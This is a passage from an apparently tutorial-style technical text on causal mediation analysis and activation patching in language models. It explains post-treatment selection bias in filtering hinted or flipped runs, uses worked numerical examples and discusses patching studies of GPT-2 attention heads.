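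A better test of the confidence route would start with a steering vector built from Phase 1, where abstaining is not an option. The analyst could add it at layer 31, where steering had its largest effect, and use a confidence signal in a later layer as the mediator. Layer 37 is a good candidate because Kumaran and colleagues could best predict Phase 1 confidence from the activations there. With the steering still on, the analyst would reset that signal to its unsteered value, read it back and count the abstentions. If the vector acted mainly by making "5" less likely, abstention would stay low after the reset, and the indirect effect would be small.

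## Choosing the examples without selecting on what the treatment changed

The order of the variables also matters when an analyst decides which examples to keep. Most studies of language models drop some, perhaps because the model can't supply the relevant fact, the hint has no effect or the output is too garbled to score. Some of these reasons, though sensible, depend on things the treatment can change. Keeping or dropping examples on that basis is called *post-treatment selection*. It can make treated and untreated runs differ in outcome even when the treatment is assigned at random and has no effect.

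The mistake is common in other fields. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 articles that reported experiments and appeared in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers dropped cases based on a variable that the treatment might have affected, or controlled for such a variable. In nine, they conditioned on a variable that their own article showed was affected by the treatment.

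### Common filters and what they remove

To classify a filter, an analyst can ask whether its result could differ between the treated and untreated versions of the same example.

| Keep the example if | Where the analyst measures it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the relevant fact | Separate runs without the treatment | Pre-treatment |
| The baseline answer is correct | An untreated run | Pre-treatment, but subject to chance |
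| The hint flipped the answer | Both runs | Post-treatment |
| The reasoning mentions the hint, or doesn't | The treated run | Post-treatment |
| The reasoning voices no suspicion of a test | Each run | Post-treatment |
| The output parses | Each run | Post-treatment |

The safest filters depend only on the prompt. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched activations between pairs of arithmetic questions, using numbers from 1 to 300 because larger ones split into several tokens. For questions with two numbers, they generated 50 pairs for each combination of four operations and six wordings, or 1,200 pairs, and reported the model's accuracy separately. In one experiment they required both questions in a pair to have the same result, which they could also check before running the model.

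Keeping only correct answers can remove a large part of the data. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave arithmetic problems to four models that made mistakes on them. This filter would drop 485 of 1,000 problems for GLM-5.3, 155 of 300 for deepseek-v4-flash, 67 of 200 for deepseek-v4-pro and 21 of 100 for glm-5.2. They also reviewed 18 papers and found several selection rules. Some analyses kept only correct responses, while one paper kept questions on which the model gave the same answer, right or wrong, with and without written reasoning.

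Studies of hints usually keep only the examples where the model's answer changes when the hint is added. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* evaluates the reasoning only where the model switches to the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026), on training models to reason more faithfully, keeps an example only if the model first answers correctly without the hint and then gives the wrong answer that the hint suggests. The number of examples left depends heavily on the type of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which compared six types, keeping only the changed answers left 3,232 cases for "unethical" hints, 650 for "consistency" and 186 for a visual pattern.

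The paper then compares how often models acknowledged each text-based hint, with rates from 35.5 per cent for "consistency" to 79.4 per cent for "unethical". These rates come from different selections of questions. A weak hint may change the model's answer only where it was nearly undecided, while a strong one also changes answers it was fairly sure of. Some of the gap between the rates could therefore be due to differences between the questions.

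Filters on what the reasoning mentions can be even stricter. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 flipped cases by whether keywords related to the hint appeared in the model's thinking and in its visible answer. Keeping only the cases whose thinking never mentioned the hint would remove 9,222 of them, and keeping only those whose visible answer mentioned it would remove 7,056.

Dropping runs in which the model suspects a test, on the grounds that its behaviour there may not be typical, can also select on something the treatment changed, because a change to the prompt can easily change that suspicion. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the share of "evaluation" verdicts by 13 to 27 percentage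 points compared with ordinary writing. Even when the system prompt stated that the model was deployed, the share was between 15 and 55 per cent. If the treatment makes a prompt more technical, this filter will therefore tend to remove more treated runs than untreated ones. If the treatment works by making the model suspect a test, the filter removes the cases in which it worked.

The parsing filter has a close parallel in experiments on people. Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names and judged how friendly the replies were. Officials answered 70.5 per cent of the emails sent under white names and 64.8 per cent of those sent under Latino names. If the officials who would answer a white name but not a Latino one would have written curt replies to Latino names, their silence makes the average reply to a Latino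 name look friendlier.

### A difference with no effect behind it

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. With or without the treatment, the model gets 10 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones wrong. But the treatment raises the share of runs in which the model voices doubt in its reasoning, from 10 to 50 per cent on easy questions and from 50 to 90 per cent on hard ones. Among questions of the same difficulty, doubt is unrelated to error.

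Over all runs, the error rate is 30 per cent in both arms (the treated and untreated groups of runs). The analyst, however, is interested in how the model behaves when it is unsure, and keeps only the runs that voice doubt:

| | Doubting runs | On easy questions | On hard questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 300 | 50 | 250 | 130 | 43.3% |
| Treated | 700 | 250 | 450 | 250 | 35.7% |

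The treatment now seems to reduce errors by 7.6 percentage points only because it changes which questions are in the comparison. Without the treatment, the model expresses doubt mostly on hard questions, which make up 83 per cent of the kept runs. With it, the model also expresses doubt on many easy questions, so the share of hard ones falls to 64 per cent. Doubt is a collider because both the treatment and the question's difficulty affect it.

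Checking the runs without doubt does not reveal the mistake, because their error rate also falls by 7.6 points, from 24.3 per cent untreated to 16.7 per cent treated. An analyst who keeps every run but controls for doubt in a regression will get the same false result. Comparing questions of equal difficulty would remove the false result, but only because difficulty is the one common cause in this example.

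Montgomery and colleagues produced a reversal of this kind with real data. They showed participants a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible U.S. Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered average willingness to keep her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. The researchers then split the sample by how close participants felt to Eid ideologically, which they had measured after the treatment. The apparent effect was +0.257 among participants who placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point scale, and −0.460 among the rest.

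The sentence about Trump had made Eid seem more conservative, raising her average rating from 3.8 to 4.8, where 7 is the most conservative. Different people therefore felt close to her in the two arms. Their average rating of their own ideology, given before the treatment, was 3.7 in the untreated arm and 4.6 in the treated arm. Selecting people on a variable measured after the treatment had unbalanced one measured before it, and would have done the same to any relevant unmeasured trait.

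A post-treatment variable can also bias an estimate without being a collider. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, shows this for regressions that control for a consequence of the mediator. Filtering on such a consequence can have the same effect. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs whose reasoning leans towards B from 20 to 80 per cent, and the model answers B in 90 per cent of leaning runs and 10 per cent of the others. The hint then raises the share of B answers from 26 to 74 per cent, an effect of 48 points. Now suppose the analyst keeps only runs in which the reasoning praises option B, which happens in 90 per cent of leaning runs and 10 per cent of the others. The shares of B answers become 65 and 88 per cent, and the effect shrinks to about 22 points. This happens without any common cause, because the filter mostly keeps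 runs in which the mediator already has its treated value, leaving less for the hint to change.

### When the selected examples form a real subgroup

With greedy decoding, an analyst can run each prompt with and without the treatment, see both results, and select prompts based on both. Statisticians call a group defined by its results under both conditions a *principal stratum*. One example is the set of prompts where the model would voice doubt with and without the treatment. In a trial on people, researchers usually can't tell who belongs to which stratum.

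Suppose that the treatment in the doubt example adds doubt to some questions and never removes it. Then 300 questions produce doubt in both runs, 400 only with the treatment and 300 in neither. The first group has an error rate of 43.3 per cent in both arms, so an analyst who compares only those questions correctly finds no effect. The false effect arose because the treated arm also included the 400 questions that produce doubt only with the treatment, and their error rate there is only 30 per cent. Filtering each arm separately can still produce this error under greedy decoding, so the analyst has to keep or drop both runs of a prompt together.

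With sampled decoding, a prompt's result in each arm can vary from run to run, so the prompt has no fixed pair of results. Filtering each arm's runs separately again leaves different questions in the two arms. Even if the analyst keeps or drops runs in pairs, some pass the filter by chance, such as a run that happened to follow a poor line of reasoning, and the role of chance can differ between the arms. Setting the temperature to zero may not avoid the problem on a commercial service. Pan and Pan found that some services returned different responses to the same request at that setting, and they kept the first response that completed.

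An effect in a principal stratum is real, but it may not hold for other prompts. Suppose a model under greedy decoding answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly. The treatment makes 10 of those answers wrong and corrects 10 of the other 40, so overall accuracy does not change. Among the prompts with a correct baseline answer, accuracy falls from 100 to 83.3 per cent, because keeping only those prompts excludes every prompt on which the treatment could have corrected the answer.

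Pan and Pan measured how far a correctness filter moves a score in practice. They changed one intermediate value in each arithmetic problem, had a program compute the new correct answer, and scored the model on whether it gave that answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7 per cent of all problems, but on 58.1 per cent of those whose original version it had solved. With S for the score on the edited problem and K = 1 for a problem that the filter keeps, the gap is

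average S among kept problems − average S among all = Cov(S, K) / P(K = 1)

The covariance Cov(S, K) measures how much S and K vary together. For GLM-5.3 it was about 0.038, and dividing by 0.515, the share of problems the filter keeps, gives a gap of 0.074, or 7.4 points. The gaps for the other three models were 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, and the last two could easily be due to chance. Variation in the number of editable steps accounted for 3.1 of GLM-5.3's 7.4 points, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Because the model solved the original problem in a separate run, the edit cannot have affected the filter. The 7.4-point gap therefore arises because the filter changes which problems the score describes, and a comparison of two kinds of edit on the kept problems would still be fair.

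Filtering on a post-treatment event sometimes leaves the arms comparable. Piccininni and Stensrud (2026), in *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms*, imagine a trial of cosmetic surgery in which only survivors can report their quality of life. The surgery causes deaths only through a reaction to the anaesthetic, and who has that reaction is unrelated to anything else that affects survival or later quality of life. The reaction therefore removes the same fraction of every kind of patient, so survivors in the two arms have the same mix of other characteristics. Comparing them gives the effect of the surgery with a harmless anaesthetic. This is a *conditional separable effect*, because it depends on splitting the treatment into a part that causes the deaths and a part that affects the outcome.

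For a filter on language-model runs, with a for the treatment and u for every other cause that the filter shares with the outcome, the condition is

P(kept | a, u) = f(a) × g(u)

For the kept runs to be comparable between arms, the treatment must multiply the chance of being kept by the same factor on every kind of question. In the doubt example, the treatment reduces the chance that a run contains no doubt from 90 to 50 per cent on easy questions (a factor of 0.56) and from 50 to 10 per cent on hard ones (a factor of 0.2), so the condition fails. If the treatment instead halved both chances, to 45 and 25 per cent, the error rate among runs without doubt would be 24.3 per cent in both arms. But the arms would be comparable only among those runs, because the error rate among doubting runs would still be 43.3 per cent untreated and 33.1 per cent treated.

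Piccininni and Stensrud use this asymmetry to explain an old puzzle. Among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke have lower mortality than the others, so smoking seems to protect them. Heavier babies don't show this pattern. If smoking lowers birth weight independently of the other causes, only the comparison among low-weight babies is distorted.

For language models, the condition might hold if steering garbled a fixed fraction of outputs at random. It would fail if hard questions needed long answers and steering mainly garbled long answers. An analyst can compare the retention factors on easy and hard questions, but this tests only the measured causes.

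### Using the same runs twice

A pre-treatment filter can also give a wrong estimate if the analyst uses the same runs to select prompts and to estimate the effect. Suppose a model under sampled decoding answers every prompt correctly 60 per cent of the time, with or without the treatment. The analyst runs each prompt once without the treatment, keeps those the model answers correctly, and runs them again with the treatment, using the original runs as the baseline. Baseline accuracy is then 100 per cent because of the selection, while accuracy with the treatment is about 60 per cent, so the treatment appears to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points when it has no effect.

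Baseline accuracy is now 100 per cent, because the analyst dropped every wrong answer. Treated accuracy is still 60 per cent, so the treatment seems to lower accuracy by 40 points. If the analyst runs the kept prompts again without the treatment, the new baseline accuracy is 60 per cent and the false effect disappears.

The size of the error depends on how much of the success in the first run was luck. If p is a prompt's chance of a correct answer, the prompt gets through the filter with probability p, so the true accuracy on kept prompts is

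average of p² / average of p

When p is 0.6 for every prompt, this ratio is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. If half the prompts have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, it is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the false loss is 25 percentage points. If every p is either 0 or 1, as with greedy decoding, no success is due to luck and reusing the runs is harmless. In the example with p = 0.9 and p = 0.3, fresh runs correctly show 75 per cent in both arms, but the kept prompts are easier than the original set.

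Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reported how large this element of luck can be. To find reasoning that a hidden influence had produced, they took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint giving the correct answer. They kept a response if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. For comparison, they used a capped number of problems that the model had solved without a hint. This left 185 hinted and 428 unhinted responses for Llama-3.1-8B, and 70 and 464 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

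In the original runs, accuracy on the hinted problems rises from 0 to 100 per cent, but both figures result from how the problems were selected. When Angdembay and colleagues ran those problems again without the hint, the model solved 59 per cent of them, and only 25 to 29 per cent failed twice in a row. The researchers therefore treat each label as describing one sampled response and do not claim that the model was unable to solve the problem without the hint.

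Their two groups also came from different problems, some the model had failed and others it had solved. A simple classifier that saw only the question could partly tell the groups apart. Given one response from each group, it ranked them correctly about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the difference between the groups' reasoning may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems. Angdembay and colleagues report this, and rest their main conclusion on a separate test in which the question-only classifier failed.

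### Flipped answers and the share that is mediated

Selecting flipped answers is a particular problem for mediation analysis because it fixes two of the potential outcomes in advance. Let Y = 1 when the model answers B, the hinted option. On every flipped question, Y(0, M(0)) = 0 and Y(1, M(1)) = 1. The total indirect effect is therefore 1 − Y(1, M(0)), which can be 0 or 1 but never −1, because the filter has removed every question on which the change in reasoning worked against the hint.

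Suppose a model under greedy decoding answers 100 questions, never choosing B without the hint:

| Questions | Hint with original reasoning, Y(1, M(0)) | Hint with its own reasoning, Y(1, M(1)) | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the hint would have produced B by the direct route, but it also led the model to write reasoning that examined and rejected the professor's claim. Over all 100 questions, the total effect is 0.50 and the total indirect effect is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.20, so 40 per cent of the effect passes through the reasoning. Among the 50 flipped questions, the share is 30/50, or 60 per cent. The higher figure is correct for the flipped questions, but it leaves out the ten on which the reasoning kept the model from answering B.

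The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. On some questions, the model might choose B without the hint, and the professor's opinion might directly push it away from B while the altered reasoning pushes it back. The indirect effect on these questions is positive, but the flip filter drops them because the final answer doesn't change.

Sampling adds a further error. In the example from the start of the report, the total indirect effect was 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. If an analyst keeps only the runs that answered B with the hint and reuses them to estimate the effect, the rate of answering B with the hint becomes 1.00 instead of 0.70. If the saved reasoning is typical, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65.

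Some of those runs would have given B without the hint, since its probability was already 0.20. If the hint never turns the model away from B, 20 of every 70 hinted B answers, or 29 per cent, would have been B anyway. The reasoning in such a run may be complete even if it doesn't mention the hint. *CRoS* reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

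### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to filter only on facts that the treatment cannot have changed, such as the wording of the prompt, a published difficulty rating or the model's accuracy in separate untreated runs. Blackwell and colleagues discuss evidence that asking people certain questions before an experiment can influence their later answers, in some cases for weeks. With a language model, the analyst can avoid this problem by taking the measurement in a separate conversation. The drawbacks of such a filter are that the results describe only the kind of prompt that passed it, and that the analyst may have to keep examples on which the model performs badly.

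Stolfo and colleagues ran into that difficulty with questions involving three numbers. GPT-J, the main model in their study, answered fewer than 10 per cent of them correctly. They trained a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on such questions until its accuracy was about 40 per cent, rather than analysing only the correct answers. They could then compare activations before and after training, although the later results come from a model they had altered.

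When a filter depends on sampled runs, the analyst should use one set of runs to select the prompts and another to estimate the effects. For example, the analyst could run each prompt ten times without the treatment, keep the prompts with at least eight correct answers, and then discard all ten runs. Everything in the estimate should come from new runs, including the saved reasoning that serves as M(0). This takes more computing time, and a few prompts will still pass the filter by luck, but that luck will no longer be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

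For outputs that don't parse, the analyst can treat failure as an outcome and report the shares of correct, incorrect and unusable answers in each arm. This keeps every example in the analysis, but it mixes the treatment's effect on reasoning with its effect on formatting. The result also depends on the scoring rule. Pan and Pan counted unparseable answers as failures in their main analysis. When they treated those answers as missing instead, the gap between kept problems and all problems shrank for all four models but stayed positive. In the email study, the analyst would similarly compare the share of all officials who sent a friendly reply between arms.

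Every study that filters its examples should report how many it kept in each arm, which takes almost no effort. A large difference is a warning sign, but equal numbers do not show that the arms are comparable. Suppose the treatment in the doubt example had reversed the pattern, producing doubt on 50 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones. The filter would keep 300 runs in each arm, but the error rates would be 43.3 and 16.7 per cent. Montgomery and colleagues likewise warn that finding no statistically significant difference in the filter variable does not rule out the bias.

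When some outcomes are missing, the analyst can bound the effect by assuming the most extreme values for them. Suppose 950 of 1,000 untreated outputs parse and 570 are correct, while 800 of 1,000 treated outputs parse and 480 are correct. Accuracy among parsed outputs is 60 per cent in both arms. Depending on how many of the unparsed answers are right, accuracy over all prompts is between 57 and 62 per cent untreated and between 48 and 68 per cent treated. The effect could be anything from −14 to +11 percentage points.

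If we assume that the treatment never makes an unparseable output parseable, we can get narrower bounds for a smaller group, the 800 prompts whose outputs parse under both conditions. At most 150 of the 570 correct untreated answers belong to prompts whose outputs the treatment makes unparseable. Untreated accuracy on the 800 is therefore between 52.5 and 71.25 per cent, compared with 60 per cent treated, so the effect on them is between −11.25 and +7.5 points. Without this assumption, the analyst can still narrow the range for all prompts by reading the 250 failed outputs. If the analyst can work out the intended answer in 150 of them, the range shrinks from 25 points to 10.

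## Replacing internal activations to measure an indirect effect

Once the analyst has ordered the variables and chosen the prompts, they can produce the crossed outcomes by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Four runs for each pair of prompts

In the *indirect object identification* task, for example, a model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. This is the treated prompt. The untreated prompt has three unrelated names in the same places: "When Alice and Peter went to the shop, David gave the bag to". Nothing in it favours "Mary" over "John". The outcome in every run is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" as the next word minus its raw score for "John". The mediator is the output of one attention head.

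For each pair of prompts, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Run the untreated prompt, store the head's output at every position as M(0), and record Y(0, M(0)).
2. Run the treated prompt, store the head's output as M(1), and record Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the treated prompt again. When the computation reaches the head, put M(0) in place of the value it has just produced, let the later layers continue from there, and record Y(1, M(0)).
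4. Run the untreated prompt again with M(1) in place of the head's own output, and record Y(0, M(1)).

For this pair, the total indirect effect is the outcome of step 2 minus the outcome of step 3, and the pure indirect effect is the outcome of step 4 minus the outcome of step 1. The analyst repeats the procedure over many pairs and averages each effect.

The run that receives the patch determines which effect the analyst measures. Patching an untreated value into the treated run gives the total indirect effect, and patching a treated value into the untreated run gives the pure indirect effect. Researchers often call the prompt on which the model does its task "clean" and the other "corrupted". *Noising* means patching a corrupted value into the clean run, and *denoising* means the reverse. In the example, the clean prompt is the treated one, so noising gives the total indirect effect. But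 if the treatment is a misleading hint, the hinted prompt is the corrupted one, and noising gives the pure indirect effect. It is therefore safer to report whether the treated or untreated run received the patch.

The first two runs are the same for every component, so measuring both effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 2 + 144 + 144 = 290 runs per pair.

Average effects can hide large variation between pairs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both effects on 1,000 pairs of this kind in GPT-2 small. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as important for the task, the standard deviation of the pure effect across pairs was larger than its average. The averages are still precise because there are so many pairs, but they don't reliably predict a head's effect on a single prompt.

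### Prompt pair, component, position and metric

Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. If the analyst had made the untreated prompt by exchanging Mary and John throughout, both prompts would repeat a name in the same place, and a head that detects the repetition would have much the same output in each. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this with L5H5 (head 5 of layer 5, counting from zero). It has the second-largest total indirect effect of all 144 heads when the untreated prompt has three unrelated names, but drops out of the top 26 when the names are exchanged.

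A closely matched pair of prompts therefore isolates one difference but hides every mechanism the prompts share. Matching them more loosely reveals more of the mechanism but makes it harder to tell which difference produced the effect.

The component can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a group of these. Even a single head contains more than one possible mediator. Replacing its attention weights changes where the head takes information from but keeps the information at each word from the current run. Replacing its output changes both. The two experiments can give different results for the same head.

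The position matters because a head computes an output at every token. If a head affects the outcome through its output at the second "John", patching it only at the last word may show no effect. Patching the head at all positions avoids this problem but does not show which position mattered.

Whether separate effects sum to the joint effect depends on the outcome metric. Suppose each of two neurons triples the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she", and together they multiply it by nine. Measured as a proportional change, each effect is 3 − 1 = 2 and the joint effect is 9 − 1 = 8, twice the sum. The logit difference is the logarithm of that ratio, so on this scale each effect is about 1.10, the joint effect is about 2.20, and the neurons don't interact. An outcome that records only which answer wins can miss effects entirely, because a patch that cuts the margin between two answers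 from 3 to 1 leaves the winner unchanged.

### Gender bias and grammatical agreement in GPT-2

In the first of two experiments on gender bias, Vig and colleagues extended the "nurse" example to 2,873 prompts by combining 17 sentence openings with 169 professions. They replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. The mediators were the neurons at that word. The average total effect on the pronoun ratio was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, the effect was only 0.12, so the bias came from training. In the trained GPT-2 small, the average effect was 129 for professions stereotyped as female but only 15 for those stereotyped as male.

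The second experiment used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The outcome was the probability of "was screaming", which would make "she" the farmer, divided by the probability of "was caring", which would make "she" the nurse. The treatment changed "she" to "he". This time the mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. Both experiments measured the pure indirect effect.

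They found that a few components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching ten well-chosen heads together had as large an effect as patching all 144, and the first six their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a search for the strongest combination leaves them out.

The main results for attention heads also come from a filtered set of prompts. Vig and colleagues dropped prompts with a negative total effect, and then the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 prompts and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results hold for the remaining prompts, which are the ones on which the treatment worked best.

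Their finding that effects add up covers two claims. The first is that a head's direct and indirect effects sum to the total, which requires the pure and total indirect effects to be equal. Across all heads and sentences, a line relating the two had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78 per cent of the variation. The second claim is that the effects of separate components sum to their joint effect. This was nearly true for heads, with gaps between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent depending on the model, but false for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' individual effects summed to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Some of that gap may come from the proportional scale, on which effects that multiply look like interactions.

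Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. Their treatment switched a sentence's subject between singular and plural, and their outcome compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and patched one neuron at a time, again measuring the pure effect. When the verb directly followed the subject, the strongest neurons' effects grew steadily towards the top of GPT-2. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. They interpreted this as two mechanisms for agreement. They left groups of neurons to future work, so their results don't show how neurons combine. The gap between 4.0 and 112.3 in the gender study suggests that the combination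 could matter a great deal.

### Why hidden common causes drop out

A prompt's difficulty can confound the relationship between a head's activity and the answer, just as it can with written reasoning. Patching removes this problem because the analyst compares two runs on the same prompt. The runs in steps 2 and 3 have identical words, weights and earlier-layer activations. They first differ in the patched head's output, so any later difference must come from it. The prompt's difficulty still affects the answer, but it affects both runs equally. In the causal graph, patching cuts every arrow that leads into the mediator.

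The analyst doesn't need to list covariates, know what the common cause is, or assume that the mediator is as good as random here. Averages over prompts are also protected from confounding, since each term in the average is a comparison within one pair. Confounding can still affect explanations of why the effect is larger on some prompts than on others. If a head matters more in long sentences, that is an association, and the cause may be length or something that tends to accompany it.

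Patching an activation replaces everything it carries. Changing "nurse" to "man" alters the subject's gender, but it also removes the information that the subject works in a hospital. If a neuron carries both, the indirect effect through it includes both. A large effect through a head therefore shows that the head transmits something that differs between the two prompts, but calling it a "gender head" requires testing prompt pairs that differ only in gender.

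The replacement value must come from a real run for the measured effects to match their definitions. Some researchers instead replace a component's activation with its average over many prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces that average, so it is neither M(0) nor M(1), and the measured effect is neither the pure nor the total indirect effect.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

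Even when the replacement value comes from a real run, inserting it may give the later layers a combination of inputs that no prompt would produce. In step 3, for example, the head's output comes from a sentence about Alice, Peter and David, while the rest of the network is processing a sentence about Mary and John. An effect measured this way might reflect how the model behaves in an artificial state and be poor evidence of how it normally works.

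Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem with a simple geometric case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the normal activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1, with one activation at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that some patches of this kind will leave the normal region unless it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

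They then measured the distance between normal and altered activations for three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into simpler features), and swapping directions learned by a search procedure. In all three, the altered activations were further from the normal ones than normal activations were from each other. They did not measure patches of whole attention heads, so how far those patches move activations from normal ones is an open question.

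Moving an activation outside the normal region is harmless if the direction of the move doesn't affect the later layers' output. It is harmful when the unusual state activates a part of the network that normal inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can happen. It assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Normal class A inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the decision to A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the third unit is then the only active unit. The experiment would seem to confirm that the network uses the added direction to recognise class A, even though for that input the change worked through a route that no normal input uses.

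A patch can also have effects that the test prompts do not reveal. In an extension of the same network, the altered activation gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts that would not normally lead to C. An analyst who tested only contexts that give A would wrongly conclude that the patch always produces A.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. When searching for directions, they also added a training penalty to keep the altered activations close to normal ones. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of a hidden route but does not rule one out.

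This problem is partly inherent in mediation analysis, because the crossed outcomes never occur on their own and the analyst has to create an artificial state to measure them. A closely matched pair of prompts makes that state less artificial, because the patched value is then closer to the one it replaces.

### The route around every component

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what was in the stream before any given component still reaches the later layers without that component. This route around the component is called its *bypass*. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

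Causal inference has a name for the variable at such a fork. A *recanting witness*, a term from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), is a variable that lies both on the route through the mediator and on a route around it. Here it is the residual stream just before the head:

prompt → stream → head → answer

prompt → stream → answer

Isolating the route through the head requires the stream to have its treated value where the head reads it and its untreated value where it bypasses the head. In a study of people, a variable has only one value at a time, so ordinary experiments cannot recover the effect along this route. In a network, the analyst can arrange this split in step 4 of the procedure, by giving the head's output its treated value while keeping everything that goes around the head untreated.

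The effect can be computed, but its interpretation remains unclear because the head's effect may depend on what the bypass is carrying. As before, the total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that in a transformer this interaction is between the head and its bypass.

To see where it comes from, write h for the head's contribution to the stream and r for everything else in it at that point. The later layers turn their sum into an outcome, Ψ(r + h). With subscripts 1 and 0 for treated and untreated values, the interaction is

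Ψ(r₁ + h₁) − Ψ(r₁ + h₀) − Ψ(r₀ + h₁) + Ψ(r₀ + h₀)

Let r and h each be a single number that the treatment changes from 0 to 1. Three simple versions of the later computation then give very different results:

| Later computation Ψ | Head and bypass untreated | Only head treated | Only bypass treated | Both treated | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
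| The sum itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum, up to a limit of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The part of the sum above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the second row, either contribution is enough, so removing the head from the treated run does not reduce the effect. In the third row, both are necessary, so the head alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda described these two cases as OR and AND circuits. The head's behaviour is the same in all three rows.

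For a real network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a general formula. Let δ_M = h₁ − h₀ be the change in the head's output and δ_B = r₁ − r₀ the change in the bypass. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four states of the stream. The reasoning is short. The effect of the head is the slope of Ψ, added up along the path from h₀ to h₁. The interaction is how much that effect changes when the bypass moves from r₀ to r₁, and the change in a slope is a second derivative. It follows that the size of the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram. If the treatment leaves the head or the bypass unchanged, or if the later layers simply add the two contributions, there is no interaction.

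When an analyst compares heads, the change in the bypass, δ_B, deserves the most attention because a small δ_B shrinks only the interaction. A small δ_M also shrinks the pure effect, to a first approximation in the same proportion. This is another reason to use closely matched prompts, which change little in the rest of the network.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking all of a model's heads by pure indirect effect and then by total indirect effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same.

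| Task and model | How the two prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | The two names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | One gendered word | 0.603 |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

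Agreement between the rankings was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the largest GPT-2 on a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Agreement thus depends on the prompts and the model as much as on the heads.

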